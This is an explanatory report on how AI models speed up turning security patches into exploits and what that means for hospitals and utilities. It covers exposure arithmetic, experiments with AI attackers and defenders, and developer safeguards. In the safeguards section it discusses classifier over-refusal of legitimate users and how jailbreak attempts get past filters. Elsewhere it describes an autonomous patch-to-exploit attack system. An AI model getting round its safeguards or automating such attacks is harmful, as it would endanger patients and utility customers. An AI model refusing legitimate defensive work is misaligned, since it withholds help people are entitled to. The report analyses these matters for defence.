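A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes and tests a fix, called a patch, then publishes it, often with a short notice about the flaw. Each customer's systems remain vulnerable until the customer installs the patch.

Hospitals and utilities that have not installed a patch may be in more danger once it is released, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the update. If the new version rejects names longer than 64 characters, for example, the old version probably mishandles them. Specialists call this comparison patch diffing. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some systems still have.

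The time during which an organisation is in danger depends on both sides' speed, counted from the day the maker publishes the fix:

exposure window = installation time − exploit time

An organisation that installs patches after 30 days is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to develop an exploit, and for almost 30 days if they need only a few hours. The table shows the same calculation for faster and slower organisations.

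| Time to install the fix | Exposure if an exploit takes 20 days | Exposure if an exploit takes a few hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | Almost 14 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | Almost 30 days |
| 90 days | 70 days | Almost 90 days |
| 365 days | 345 days | Almost 365 days |

Faster exploits increase exposure proportionally most for organisations that patch promptly, because an owner that takes a year to patch was already exposed for most of that year. For slow organisations, it may matter more that exploits are becoming easier to produce, because attackers have never used most published flaws. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) compared 248,176 public records of flaws with CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks, which held 1,656, or about 0.7% as many. If exploits become easy to produce, attackers could use many more of the flaws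 that a slow organisation has left open.

### How fast can AI turn a patch into an exploit?

For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested whether Claude models could use security patches to build exploits for the flaws they fix. The models received 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. They could see what had changed and test the versions from before and after the fix, but they had no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight. It finished the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two.

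Firefox is open-source software, so anyone can see a fix in its public code before the update reaches users. The first flaw that Mythos Preview exploited was fixed in the code 18 days before the corrected version came out. An attacker with the model could therefore have had a working exploit more than two weeks before users could protect themselves.

Windows was harder because its source code is secret, but Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 Windows patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each exploit cost about $2,000 in model fees. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. IT departments that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider that practice.

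For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used.

The experiment covers only part of an attack, though. The Firefox test used the component on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections. All the Windows flaws require the attacker to already have access to the machine. The attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic ran its public models without their safeguards, so an ordinary customer might get less help from them.

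### Have attackers done this?

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attack system called exploit_agent, which Google had found on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, wrote an exploit for any likely flaw and ran it automatically (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026). Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack of this kind. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee called exploit_agent the first case the company had identified in which attackers automated everything from discovering the flaw to breaking in (Information Age, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026).

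The server also held stolen data, so the operator had broken into at least some organisations, but Google did not say how many (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Some of the AI-written exploits failed, and autonomous tools often left traces that defenders could recognise. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, not hospitals or utilities.

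In August, attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, when the flaws became public. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also used AI-written exploits began to hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the whole network's user accounts within minutes. An organisation that took 30 days to fix its servers would have been exposed to this campaign for 26 days.

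### What do the figures on real attacks show?

Estimates of how long attackers take differ so much that they seem contradictory. All three in the table come from companies that sell security products or advice.

| Estimate | Flaws counted | Time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | Exploited flaws that Google tracked | Mean of minus 7 days |
| Rapid7, July to September 2026 | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in that quarter | Mean of 3 days |
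| Heaton, August 2026 | 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median of 272 days |

The average in Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is negative because attackers used many of the flaws as zero-days, before a patch existed. Installing patches faster does not help against those attacks. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Nearly all of the fall since 2018 came before coding agents could do much of this work, so AI cannot be the main reason for it.

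Rapid7 counted only flaws that attackers had just started to exploit, which skews its estimate towards quick attacks. Heaton's median probably overstates the delay, because it runs to the date CISA confirmed an attack, which may be long after the first one. CISA also started its catalogue only in 2021, so older flaws entered it late. The estimates agree better than they seem to, because attackers exploit some flaws at once and find uses for others years later. In Heaton's count, about 13% of flaws were in use by the day of publication, while 47% took more than a year to be confirmed.

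Security companies disagree about how much AI has changed the exploitation of software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 accepts that AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find, but says a similar increase in attacks "hasn't materialized." Rapid7 says in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked described AI as a working part of an attack. The true share of attacks that use AI may be higher, since victims rarely see the attacker's tools.

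There is less doubt that organisations patch slowly. The credit rating agency Moody's found that they took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If attackers need three days and an organisation needs 87, it is exposed for about 84 days, though this estimate is rough because the two figures cover different flaws. Moody's used data from February 2026 and did not report hospitals and utilities separately, but there are good reasons to think that many of their systems take longer to patch.

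### Why hospitals and power plants take longer

A hospital can usually update its office computers itself, but it generally has to wait for the manufacturer to test an update for a scanner or an infusion pump, because a change that is harmless on a laptop might interrupt a scan or a dose. The US Food and Drug Administration does not normally need to review an update that only improves security, so the wait is mostly for the manufacturer. Technicians then have to take each device out of use to update it, which is difficult on a full intensive care ward. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected devices to have a plan for supplying patches, but hospitals will keep using older devices for years.

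Hospitals also have to find out which of their systems have the flaw. They may not know that they have Java, a common programming platform, because it often comes hidden inside other products. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) describes hospital teams responding to a US government warning about a Java flaw on 17 November 2026. They checked internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs, and installed fixes as quickly as they could. A day after the warning, the American Hospital Association knew of no disruption to hospitals beyond this work. Hospitals can evidently move fast in a well-publicised emergency, but they could hardly repeat the effort for every serious flaw.

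At a power plant, the main constraint on patching is often the maintenance schedule. Suppose a plant can update its control system only during a yearly shutdown. If patches come out evenly through the year, the average wait is six months, and a patch released just after the shutdown waits almost a year. Even under the mandatory standards for the more important parts of the North American grid, utilities only have to check for new patches every 35 days, and then have another 35 days to install them or write a plan to reduce the risk in some other way.

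Makers don't fix flaws in equipment they no longer support, so owners have to replace it or keep attackers away from it. A flaw that goes unfixed for a long time is much less dangerous in a controller that outsiders cannot reach than in a login page on the internet.

### Project Glasswing: flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and the largest attempt so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026, the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software before attackers had similar models. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

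The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the table tracks the flaws it found in them.

| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to the projects | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September 2026 | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 202 in Anthropic's public record, 421 on its dashboard |
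| November 2026 | No newer figure | No newer figure | 217 |

The May figures for flaws reported and fixed come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported Garrity's newer count in November. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

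Most of the delay comes from people checking the findings. Anthropic or an outside firm usually confirms each flaw before reporting it, and then the project's maintainers, often volunteers, write the fix. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The model's findings also need checking. Security firms and Anthropic examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were serious. Garrity found that the public record contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the data was hard to make sense of, and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details.

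But 217 is far too low a measure of what the model has achieved. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Anthropic also says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Organizations can therefore fix flaws quickly when they find the flaws themselves, control the software and have paid staff to repair it.

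### A five-step weakness for under £150

The UK's AI Security Institute tested its own systems with AI models. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the cloud platform that its researchers use. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

One model found a way to do so by combining five steps, for under £150 in model fees. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in fees, and AISI fixed the problems it found.

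The engineers' time was a larger cost. Asking a model to read the source code was easy to set up, but it took more human time than the other methods because it produced many false or exaggerated warnings that only the most experienced engineers could sort out. A small hospital could afford the £150, but it may not employ anyone who can tell which warnings matter. If it found a flaw in a product it had bought, it could only report the flaw and wait for a fix.

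AI may also take over some of the repair work. Google DeepMind (2025) described CodeMender, an agent that traces a flaw to its cause and writes a patch. In one case, a crash report pointed to a memory error, but the agent found the actual mistake in another part of the program.

In 2024, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced UPGRADE, a programme with more than $50 million in funding to automate the later steps in hospitals. It plans to build accurate software copies of hospital devices, test fixes on the copies, and then install the fixes within days and with as little interruption as possible. This would address hospitals' fear that an update will break something, but manufacturers would still have to accept a test on a copy in place of their own.

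### Do defenders win because they can scan first?

Optimists argue that software makers have an advantage over attackers because they have the source code and can search it for flaws before release. Fixing a flaw once at that stage protects every future customer. If models find most of the flaws in new software before it is released, attackers will have fewer to use. Anthropic expects this in the long run, but warns of a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

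Hospitals and utilities may be worse off during that period, because each published fix gives attackers a new clue. The number of known flaws that an organisation has not yet patched is roughly:

unpatched flaws = fixes published per month × months to install each one

If a hospital's software gets 20 security fixes a month and each takes three months to install, the hospital has about 60 known but unfixed flaws at any time. If AI helps software makers find three times as many flaws, that number will rise to about 180 unless the hospital can cut the installation time to one month. The number of fixes is already rising. Microsoft broke its own record for security fixes three months in a row in 2026, and Anthropic says that one release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many as usual.

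Attackers can usually work out a flaw from its patch more easily than they can discover it from scratch, so Google expects them to prefer flaws that already have patches. Leaving flaws unfixed would still be safe only if attackers could not find them on their own.

Defenders also had a head start of only about seven months. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well in AISI's tests as a later Mythos model. An organisation that takes 87 days to install a patch needed to have it within about the first four months to finish in time. A plant that shuts down once a year may have had no chance to install any patches.

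The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for software that updates itself, such as browsers and cloud services, and weakest for scanners and controllers. Many hospital and utility office systems are in between. Their owners could gain a lot from turning on automatic updates where a failed update would not endanger anyone.

### When there is nothing to patch

Installing every patch immediately would still leave attackers many ways in. Exploits were the starting point for about 32% of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant division investigated in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Most of the other intrusions began in ways that no patch would have stopped, such as stolen passwords or deceptive emails. Patching also would not have stopped the exploits that used zero-days, which are flaws attacked before a patch exists.

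A criminal broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 through weak passwords, and hackers disrupted American water utilities through controllers that the owners had connected to the internet. A controller may accept commands from anyone by design, not because of a software flaw.

Owners can often correct such mistakes much faster than they can patch, because they do not have to wait for a manufacturer. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after the October attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets, the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France fell by 71% by the middle of the month.

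## What stops a break-in from becoming a lasting outage?

Organisations can close many of the ways in, but some intruders will still get through. Most won't cause a lasting outage, because several more things have to go wrong before patients or customers lose a service for long. Faster attackers greatly weaken some of the remaining protections but barely affect others.

### How the chances multiply

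A typical attack has to get through four stages. The intruder has to enter the IT network, reach the operational technology (OT) or clinical systems, and cause a real effect there, such as stopping a pump or locking patient records. The effect then has to last longer than the staff can manage without those systems. The expected number of lasting outages is:

lasting outages = attempts × chance of entering IT × chance of reaching OT or clinical systems × chance of a real effect × chance that the effect outlasts the fallback

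Each chance applies only to attacks that got through the stage before. The table follows 1,000 attempts, using invented numbers.

| Stage | Chance of getting through | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the IT network | 5% | 50 |
| Reaching OT or clinical systems | 10% | 5 |
| Causing a real effect | 20% | 1 |
| Outlasting the fallback | 10% | 0.1 |

On average, these attempts would cause 0.1 lasting outages, or one for every 10,000 attempts. If agents let attackers make ten times as many attempts, the expected number rises to 1. If defenders then halve the attackers' chances of success at two of the later stages, it falls to 0.25. Defenders can therefore offset much of a large increase in attacks without preventing any attempts.

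Better agents could also raise the chance of success at each stage. If all four chances rise by half, the expected number of lasting outages rises about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). Combined with ten times as many attempts, this would raise the expected number from 0.1 to about 5.

Removing a stage can do as much harm as increasing the number of attempts. If every intruder who gets in can also reach the controllers, the chance of passing the second stage rises from 10% to 100%, which has the same effect as ten times as many attempts. Many hospitals keep patient records on the ordinary IT network, so an intruder who gets in can reach them without passing a second stage.

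The formula treats attacks as separate events, but attackers learn from each one, and a method that works on one utility's controller may work on a hundred others. A break-in at a shared supplier can also disrupt many organisations at once. An average of 0.1 outages could mean a one in ten chance of an outage at one hospital, or a one in 500 chance of outages at 50 hospitals together. The 50 outages would be much harder to cope with. Simultaneous attacks also make the fallback less reliable, because hospitals and utilities rely on the same neighbours, repair crews and outside experts.

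### Keeping intruders away from the controls

The cheapest improvement for many utilities is to take their controllers off the internet. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported that many devices affected in the summer's attacks on American water systems should not have been online. Many also had default passwords or no password, and shared a network with other systems. A faster attacker finds exposed controllers sooner, but speed does not help them reach a controller that isn't connected. Finding every connection is difficult because contractors sometimes install modems without telling anyone.

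If staff or contractors need remote access, the owner can require a second check at login. Microsoft researchers studied accounts on the company's cloud service in 2023 and found that this cut the risk of a takeover by about 99%. Agents can try stolen passwords much faster than people, but with the second check, a correct password is no longer enough to log in. Criminals can still get around the check by stealing the token that a service issues after a successful login, as the ShinyHunters group did. The owner of an old controller usually has to put the check on the system people use to reach it.

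In a survey by SANS (2025), a company that trains security staff, only 13% of industrial organisations had full controls on remote access, and unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of all incidents.

Segmentation works at the second stage of the chain. It divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. For example, a firewall between the office and the plant might allow only a few kinds of message between a few named computers. SANS reports that, in incidents studied by the security company Dragos, the same kinds of intrusion were slower, easier to notice and easier to manage in well-divided networks. This evidence is useful because it comes from real attacks, but companies that divide their networks well are probably better at other defences too, and Dragos sells products for protecting industrial networks.

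Segmentation between IT and operational technology (OT) fails if the same password works on both. In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 industrial security professionals, 31% of those whose organisations had had an incident in the past year said it involved stolen credentials that worked for both IT and OT (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*).

A one-way data link is a stricter barrier. It usually has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the office's side, so readings can leave the plant but no command can come back through the link, however fast or capable the attacker's agent is. The NSA and other US agencies recommend such links for sending plant data to the databases that store it. But engineers who need to change settings from outside must use another route, and an intruder may find it.

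John Strand, who owns a security firm, called this sort of advice good but 15 or 20 years late. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) quotes him as saying that owners can't easily replace many old systems, and can't even isolate some of them without serious problems. A utility may have to interrupt the water supply to rearrange the network that controls it. Segmenting the network at such a site takes years, and attackers' tools improve every few months in the meantime.

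### Noticing an intruder in time

A barrier that only slows an intruder down is useful if somebody notices and reacts before the intruder gets past it:

time to notice + time to respond < time the intruder needs

Faster attackers weaken existing defences most here. Townsend reported that the models in Booz Allen's test reached the industrial controls in about 16 minutes. A security team that noticed them after ten minutes and needed another hour to cut off the right machine would have been too late.

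Industrial networks should be easier to monitor than office networks because controllers exchange much the same messages all day. The US agencies advise owners to look for commands from a computer that no engineer uses, changes with no matching work order, and connections whose timing suggests a script rather than a person. An agent that works quickly and tries many things may stand out more than a patient human intruder, as several of the tests described earlier found. A hospital's network is harder to monitor because thousands of people use it in different ways at all hours.

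In practice, detection is often slow. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reported that organisations in the 2026 SANS survey caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved Zero Energy in about 15 hours, so an intruder working at that speed might have finished before most of these organisations noticed, unless conspicuous activity exposed it sooner.

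A survey reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* found that 68% of critical infrastructure leaders couldn't see every device connected to their networks. Specialised monitoring products found 38% of the incidents in the SANS survey, more than any other method, while human operators noticed 20%. But 43% of respondents said budget was the main obstacle to better monitoring. Several of the seven security companies that sponsored the survey sell monitoring products.

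A small hospital or utility with nobody on watch at night can pay an outside company to monitor its network, or let software disconnect suspicious machines automatically. The software is fast enough to stop an agent, but a false alarm could disconnect a machine that a nurse or plant operator needs.

### What happens when an agent faces a defender?

Most tests of AI attackers leave out active defenders, but a few experiments in 2026 added AI defenders that could respond during the attack.

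*ZERO-APT* (2026) tested AI attackers in five scenarios against an automated defender at three levels of strength, with 100 attempts by each attacker at each level. The best attacker succeeded in 94% of attempts against the weakest defender, 77% against the middle one and 52% against the strongest. Claude Code's success rates were 94%, 63% and 37%. The strongest defender therefore more than halved Claude Code's success rate compared with the weakest, but was still far from a complete defence.

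*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of placing defenders. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had an hour to collect hidden flags, as in a capture-the-flag problem. In one arrangement, a defender guarded a single machine at a seemingly important point. In others, either one central defender controlled every machine or each machine had its own defender.

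| Network | No defender | One machine guarded | Every machine guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine barely helped, because the attacker used an identical machine next to it. Guarding every machine stopped the attacker completely, but in the larger network the defenders did this by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach any server, which in a hospital would itself be an outage.

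The central defender cost $1.31 in model fees for the hour on the larger network. Even a small hospital could afford that, but it would have to trust an AI with administrator access to all its systems.

The same researchers then ran longer exercises on more realistic networks. In one, which modelled a technology company, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours when there was no defender. It used default or reused passwords and exploited no software flaws. When a defender that also ran on Opus 4.6 was added, the attacker took over six machines in about 12 hours and still gained control of the network's user accounts. The defender had changed the staff passwords, but the monitoring system's records contained the new ones, and that system still had its factory password.

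The other exercise modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency. When nobody opposed the attacker, it eventually took over all 16 machines. It took over none when a defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later.

This result is less impressive than it looks. The unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours in total, while the defended run lasted under seven. One unopposed session of about four hours captured only three machines. The researchers also tried a weaker defender that misplaced many of its firewall rules, and the attacker again captured nothing. They attributed this mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place. Such ordinary precautions may therefore explain much of the defended run's result too.

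The defenders also had the passwords, full plans of the network and half an hour to prepare. Those advantages are fair for a defender that runs permanently, though few hospitals have such complete plans. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that sells security AI and supplied the weaker defender. In the company exercise, that defender locked itself out after four hours by changing its own login settings, and the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender.

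Models may also need a lot of supporting software to defend a network well. Simbian, a company that sells AI defence tools, said leading models "failed miserably out of the box" as defenders, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Attackers and defenders will both get better models, and the experiments suggest that a well-placed AI defender can keep up with an AI attacker of the same generation. But most small hospitals and utilities have no such defender yet.

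### Stopping dangerous commands

An intruder who reaches the controls still has to understand the process well enough to do harm, and a separate safety system may then override the intruder's command. Power grids also have protective relays, which measure current, voltage or frequency and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if a reading is abnormal. These relays react much faster than any agent, so an attacker's speed matters far less than whether the attacker can change the relays' settings.

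Attackers have tried to disable safety equipment. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, later called Triton, had a mistake that made the controllers shut the plant down safely, and the shutdown led investigators to the attack. The plant had connected the controllers to a network the intruders could reach and had left a physical key on them in the position that allows reprogramming. In a 2016 attack on the grid in Kyiv, attackers also tried to disable protective relays, but failed because of an error in their code.

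Both attacks failed partly because the attackers' code contained mistakes. Coding agents are good at finding these, though they would probably need similar equipment to test on. Turning the physical key to the locked position is free, and an agent can't turn it back.

These systems protect people and machinery by stopping the process, which may satisfy an attacker who only wants an outage. They still help prevent a lasting outage, because operators can restart an undamaged turbine much sooner than they can replace a broken one.

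### Getting the systems back

A backup lets an organisation restore its systems without paying a ransom, provided the attacker has not destroyed the backup. Agents can search a network for backups quickly, but they can't reach a copy on a disconnected disk or tape. The organisation loses only what has changed since the last copy, so a hospital that copies its records every night might lose a day of test results.

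Restoring systems can take months even when the data is recoverable. In May 2021, ransomware forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its IT systems nationwide. The criminals handed over the key to unlock the files within a week, but the health service didn't finish restoring its servers until September. Staff had to rebuild machines, check that the intruders had left nothing behind, and reconnect systems in an order that worked.

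Industrial sites also have to check whether an intruder changed a controller's program. Such a change may not be obvious until, for example, a pump overheats, so engineers need a trusted master copy to compare the program with. If the change is older than the oldest backup, restoring any backup also restores the change. Hoffman, writing for SANS, reports that nearly half of the industrial incidents in its 2025 survey were detected within a day, but almost a fifth took more than a month to fix.

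Practice seems to help. In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents thought they could bring their most critical site back within a day, compared with 46% of those that tested their plans at least once a year and included control systems in their recovery planning. These are estimates by the people responsible, and Hinton cites research by the backup company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

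### How long can people manage without computers?

The last protection is to keep operating by hand. Waterworks operators drive to the pumps and valves and set them manually. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews went to the circuit breakers and closed them by hand. Hospitals have downtime procedures, which usually include paper forms, printed lists of patients' medicines and a separate computer with a recent copy of the records.

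*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that US policy on AI security should give much more weight to keeping services running during an attack. It cites the SANS finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they could do so partially, and 40% did not know.

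The last group may be the most worrying, though some of those who didn't know may still be able to operate manually. The survey also covered many industries, and a town's pumps are easier to run by hand than a refinery. In the July attacks, some water utilities switched to manual operation without interrupting the supply.

Senior managers were more optimistic. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the whole IT network. Yet only 58% of their organisations' exercises had to include the plant managers and operators who would do the manual work, so that expectation may be untested in many cases.

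Two days is often not long enough. In 42% of the ransomware incidents in the main survey, a site or system was down for more than a week (eight to 30 days in 31% of incidents, and one to three months in 11%). Some of these may have been minor systems.

Staff numbers usually limit how long manual operation can last. Suppose one person normally supervises a utility's 20 pumping stations from a screen. If workers instead have to visit each station twice in every eight-hour shift, and each visit takes 45 minutes including the drive, the visits take 30 hours of work per shift. That requires four people per shift, or 12 a day. A utility with six field workers could manage this for a day or two, but not for a month. In the SANS survey, 68% also said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an attack or put it at severe risk.

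Hospitals face the same limit, and tired staff working from paper charts make more mistakes. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has advised them since 2023 to prepare for four weeks or more without critical systems. The advice is reasonable, since Monadnock Community Hospital was still turning ambulances away more than three weeks after its systems failed. A small hospital may have only a few IT staff, who would have to investigate the attack, rebuild the systems and help the wards at the same time.

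AI affects this stage less directly than the others. Nurses can use paper charts however fast an attacker works, but agents that find and delete every backup could extend an outage from days to weeks.

### Why one lost plant matters less than one lost hospital

A grid joins many power stations, and its operator keeps enough spare capacity ready to cover the sudden loss of the largest one. When a small British plant stopped for four days in July 2026, other plants could easily replace its output. If a grid has 1,000 megawatts in reserve and each small plant produces 20 megawatts, an attacker would have to stop more than 50 running plants at about the same time to exceed the reserve.

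A grid can suddenly lose many generators without an attack. In August 2019, after a lightning strike in England, a large offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired power station and many small generators disconnected almost at once. Many of the small generators disconnected because their own protective relays responded incorrectly to the disturbance. The grid lost more power than it had in reserve, so automatic relays cut off about a million customers to stop the failure from spreading. Power returned within an hour.

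If 50 plants share a contractor, a type of controller or a remote control service, an attacker could cause a similar failure without breaking into each one separately. Operators could probably restore power within hours if the equipment was undamaged, but damage at many sites could cause a power shortage lasting months because replacement parts are scarce.

A town with one hospital has no such reserve, so if the hospital stops taking ambulances, they have to drive to the next town. A region with several hospitals can absorb the loss of one, but with less margin than a grid usually has. Suppose ten equally large hospitals are each 85% full. If one closed and the others took its patients, they would be about 94% full. If two closed, the other eight would need to be 106% full, so they would not have room for every patient.

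## What can AI developers and governments do to limit the attacks?

A hospital can strengthen its own defences, but it can't control how many people attack it or what tools they use. AI developers have some influence over both. Governments can regulate the developers, require hospitals and utilities to protect themselves, and help those that can't afford to.

### How developers try to stop misuse

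Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some attacks. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also run a classifier, usually a smaller model, which reads the conversation and estimates how likely it is to be misuse. The system blocks the answer if that estimate passes a set level. Account monitoring covers longer stretches of activity, so it can catch an attack split into harmless-looking jobs, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company.

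Defenders ask for the same help as attackers, which complicates every safeguard. A penetration tester and a criminal may both want an agent to find a way into a hospital's network. The tester has a contract with the hospital, but the model can't verify that the contract is genuine. A stricter classifier will stop more criminals, but also more testers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection, refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests in tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are averages over many kinds of harm, so those for cyberattacks alone may differ.

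If the same rates applied in everyday use and one request in 1,000 was harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the model would refuse about 89 of the 100 harmful ones and about 18,500 of the harmless ones. More than 99% of its refusals would affect legitimate users. The real error rate on harmless requests is probably much lower, because testers tend to choose ones that look suspicious. But attackers are so rare among users that even a small error rate can affect far more defenders than attackers.

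Instead of refusing a blocked request, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. A tester whom the classifier wrongly flags therefore still gets some help. An attacker might too, though Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. The hackers in Anthropic's September report did serious damage with models below the Fable level.

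Some users get past safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of presenting a request that makes the model ignore its restrictions. One jailbreak prompted US export controls in 2026. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If monitoring shut the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to just under 10%. The classifier's effectiveness against repeated attempts therefore depends on account monitoring, and the 99% figure covers only one known technique.

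### Stronger models for vetted defenders

Developers can reduce the conflict between blocking attackers and helping defenders by offering different versions of a model to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team.

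This gives defenders a head start, as Anthropic also tried to do with Project Glasswing. But a vetting programme favours organisations with security staff who can apply for access and use the model. Forrester argues that Mythos has widened the gap between rich and poor defenders, because using it requires both approval and "a hefty wallet".

At Mythos 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a security review that reads 100 million tokens and writes five million would cost $1,000 in model fees. The larger cost may be the time of staff who can judge the results, as AISI found with its own systems.

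A small hospital may therefore benefit more if the company that makes its records software has access, since that company can fix a flaw for every customer. But the company may not notice that the hospital has left a login page open to the internet.

Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves. Stolen access to Mythos would be more useful than the ordinary keys that the French-speaking activist used, so the developer has to keep monitoring customers after it approves them.

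### When is a model too dangerous for an ordinary release?

Developers set thresholds in advance, usually as descriptions of what a dangerous model could do, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reached the lower one, High, if it removed existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target. It reached the upper one, Critical, if, for instance, it could produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. High models needed safeguards before release, and Critical models also needed them during development.

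OpenAI placed both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk, but a phrase such as "reasonably hardened" leaves a lot to judgement. GPT-6 Astra did well on Zero Energy but not against Irregular's hardened targets, so a developer could reach different conclusions depending on which test it used.

Companies also choose their own thresholds and decide whether their models have reached them. The threshold changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concern AI research and biological and chemical weapons, not cyberattacks. Some companies bring in outside testers, as Reflection did when it had Irregular evaluate Beam's cyber abilities.

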